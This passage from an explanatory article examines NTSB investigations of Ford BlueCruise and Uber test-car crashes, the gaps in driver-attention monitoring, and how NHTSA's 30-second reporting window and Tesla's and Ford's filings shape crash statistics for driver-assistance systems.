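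The driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. The system warned him twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the impact. In the last 5 seconds he looked mainly at the screen and glanced ahead three times. The NTSB puts the total length of these glances at no more than 0.4 seconds in one place and about 1 second in another. He told the police that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all."

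The second crash happened at 3:16 am on 3 March, in roadworks on a Philadelphia motorway. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. Another Mach-E hit the Elantra at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing the drivers of both stopped cars. Again, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. A picture from the car's camera, taken 2 seconds before the impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone above the steering wheel.

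A rough calculation of how much room each driver had assumes a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, as in the driver models used to study attacks, and braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia | Philadelphia, at the speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at which the stopped car came into view | 1,300 ft | 524 ft | 524 ft |
| Distance needed to react and stop | 580 ft | 540 ft | 280 ft |

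The San Antonio driver could have taken more than six seconds to notice the Honda and still have stopped in time. In Philadelphia, a driver who braked as soon as the Elantra came into view would still have hit it at about 15 mph, although steering around it might have avoided the crash. The Philadelphia driver may have had even less time to react, because a car ahead swerved around the Elantra shortly before the crash and may have hidden it until then.

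### Why the car did nothing

Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph. At that speed the sensors have to detect objects far ahead, where the system is more likely to misclassify a sign or a bridge as a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily is dangerous too. The owner's manual doesn't specifically mention this limit.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate system that acts only when its confidence in a hazard reaches 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence of 0. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary car at night at such speeds. Both crashes would therefore probably be absent from a count of malfunctions, as they would be from a count of takeovers.

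The camera that watches the driver didn't help either, because its software rated both drivers as attentive in the last 5 seconds before the crash. BlueCruise warns a driver who looks away for 5 seconds straight, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this for an hour, with eyes off the road 96% of the time, without getting a warning. In Philadelphia, the software couldn't distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in the driver's line of sight to the road.

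A log could also record the Philadelphia crash as an ordinary takeover. After the impact, BlueCruise's status changed from hands-free to off, and the recorder registered a driver override 0.2 seconds after the impact, presumably because of the collision. Software that looks for a switch from on to off, and then for a driver input around the same time, might count this as a takeover. If the software doesn't count a takeover, the miles driven before the crash still add to exposure, so the takeover rate falls slightly.

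### A safety driver who steered too late

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel. The table follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), except for the time of the alert, which comes from *Blind Spot*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

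| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The safety driver, whose phone was streaming a television show, looked down |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the pedestrian, whom it classified first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking merely to soften an impact |
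| About 1 second | The safety driver looked up |
| About 0.2 seconds | The system alerted the safety driver |
| 0.02 seconds | The safety driver began to steer left, at 39 mph |

At that speed, a car travels about 35 centimetres in 0.02 seconds. The driver disengaged the system by grabbing the wheel, so a log of the drive would contain one takeover, just as if the driver had steered around a parked van. The takeover would even look fast, because the first steering input came about 0.18 seconds after the alert. That is too quick to be a reaction to the alert; the driver had already looked up.

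The NTSB concluded that an attentive safety driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised how Uber organised the work. Less than five months before the crash, according to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The NTSB found that this made the job more demanding for the remaining person, although a new tablet display had made monitoring somewhat simpler. A rate of interventions per mile would not have shown this extra burden.

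Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's system was driving. A camera filmed the safety drivers, but Uber rarely reviewed the video. After the crash, it put a second person back in the car, began to monitor drivers' attention in real time, and made Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving.

### The 30-second window

The Tempe car was under manual control for the last 0.02 seconds before impact. If regulators counted only crashes in which the automation was on at impact, they could mistake this one for a crash in manual driving.

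NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current US order on crash reporting, avoids this problem by requiring companies to consider whether the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Even a failed attempt to switch the system on during that period counts. For driver assistance, a company must report a crash within five days of learning that someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the only trigger is that a vehicle had to be towed away, the five-day requirement applies only to Levels 3 to 5.

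The order doesn't explain why the window is 30 seconds, but having a window means that crashes just after a takeover are counted. If a driver looks up, sees a stationary lorry and brakes one second before hitting it, the braking switches the system off, and the car is under manual control when it crashes. The crash still counts under the order because the system was on less than 30 seconds earlier. In the Swedish road study, drivers looked at the road less than usual for 15 seconds after a takeover request. The window is twice that long, so it should also include many crashes caused by a hasty or confused takeover.

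Reports under the order also include some unrelated crashes. A driver might switch the system off at a motorway exit, then run a red light and crash 25 seconds later. A report is evidence that the system had recently been on, but someone still has to work out whether that contributed to the crash.

Companies can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes involving driver assistance and Tesla reported 2,439, about 85% of the total for all companies. These counts can't show how much more dangerous one company's systems are than the other's, because Tesla learned of most of its crashes from data that the cars transmitted, whereas Ford's cars didn't transmit whether an airbag had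 deployed. The NTSB concludes that the database probably understates the number of such crashes.

The order doesn't require companies to report how far people drive with the assistance on, so the database lacks the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA collect that mileage, but NHTSA had not acted on this by March 2026.

### Teslas that stopped in live lanes

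In each of two crashes in October 2025, one in Seminole County, Florida, and the other in Mesa, Arizona, a Tesla Model 3 was standing still in a motorway lane when another vehicle hit it from behind, and the Tesla's driver died. The news site Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed under the order, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. The reports list the car's speed as 0 mph and the assistance status as "verified engaged".

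Tesla withheld the description of what happened, the software version, and whether the system was meant to operate on that road. The NHTSA order lets companies claim confidentiality only for these three items. The public therefore can't tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or the more capable Full Self-Driving, why they stopped, or whether the drivers tried to move them. Because of the 30-second window, "verified engaged" may not mean that the assistance was still on when the other vehicle hit.

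TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* suggests two possible explanations. The cars may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, in which case the drivers needed to press the accelerator and didn't do so in time. Or the drivers may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the system may have stopped the cars because nobody was responding. In that case, the drivers may have been unable to take over, and the safety procedure left the cars in a very dangerous place.

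An official investigation may reveal more about a crash than a company's filing does. In June 2026, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) already uses electronic data recovered from the car, though the information is preliminary.

### From single crashes to frequencies

The San Antonio crash alone shows that a drive without takeovers can still need one. Recorder data also show how the crash happened, including the direction of the driver's last glance. But no number of such cases can show how often drivers miss a takeover.

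NTSB reports can't show what share of needed takeovers drivers miss, because the NTSB investigates crashes and a successful takeover usually prevents one. If the San Antonio driver had looked up and changed lanes, there would be no report, and at most one more takeover in Ford's data. Suppose drivers using BlueCruise fail to react to two stopped vehicles and hit them. The NTSB would have the same two crashes to investigate whether drivers had come up behind 10,000 stopped vehicles and missed 0.02% of the takeovers they needed to make, or had come up behind only 20 and missed 10%.

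A single crash also doesn't show what would have happened without the automation. The Philadelphia driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. The NTSB thinks that relying too much on BlueCruise contributed to her distraction. This is plausible, but drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without driver assistance. Crashes involving alcohol account for around 30% of American road deaths.

Estimating a system's effect on crash rates requires comparing many similar cars with and without it. The NTSB cites one such study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. The study compared BMW and Nissan vehicles with driver assistance to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking. The vehicles with driver assistance did not have lower crash rates. They dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result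 may not apply to newer hands-free systems such as BlueCruise.
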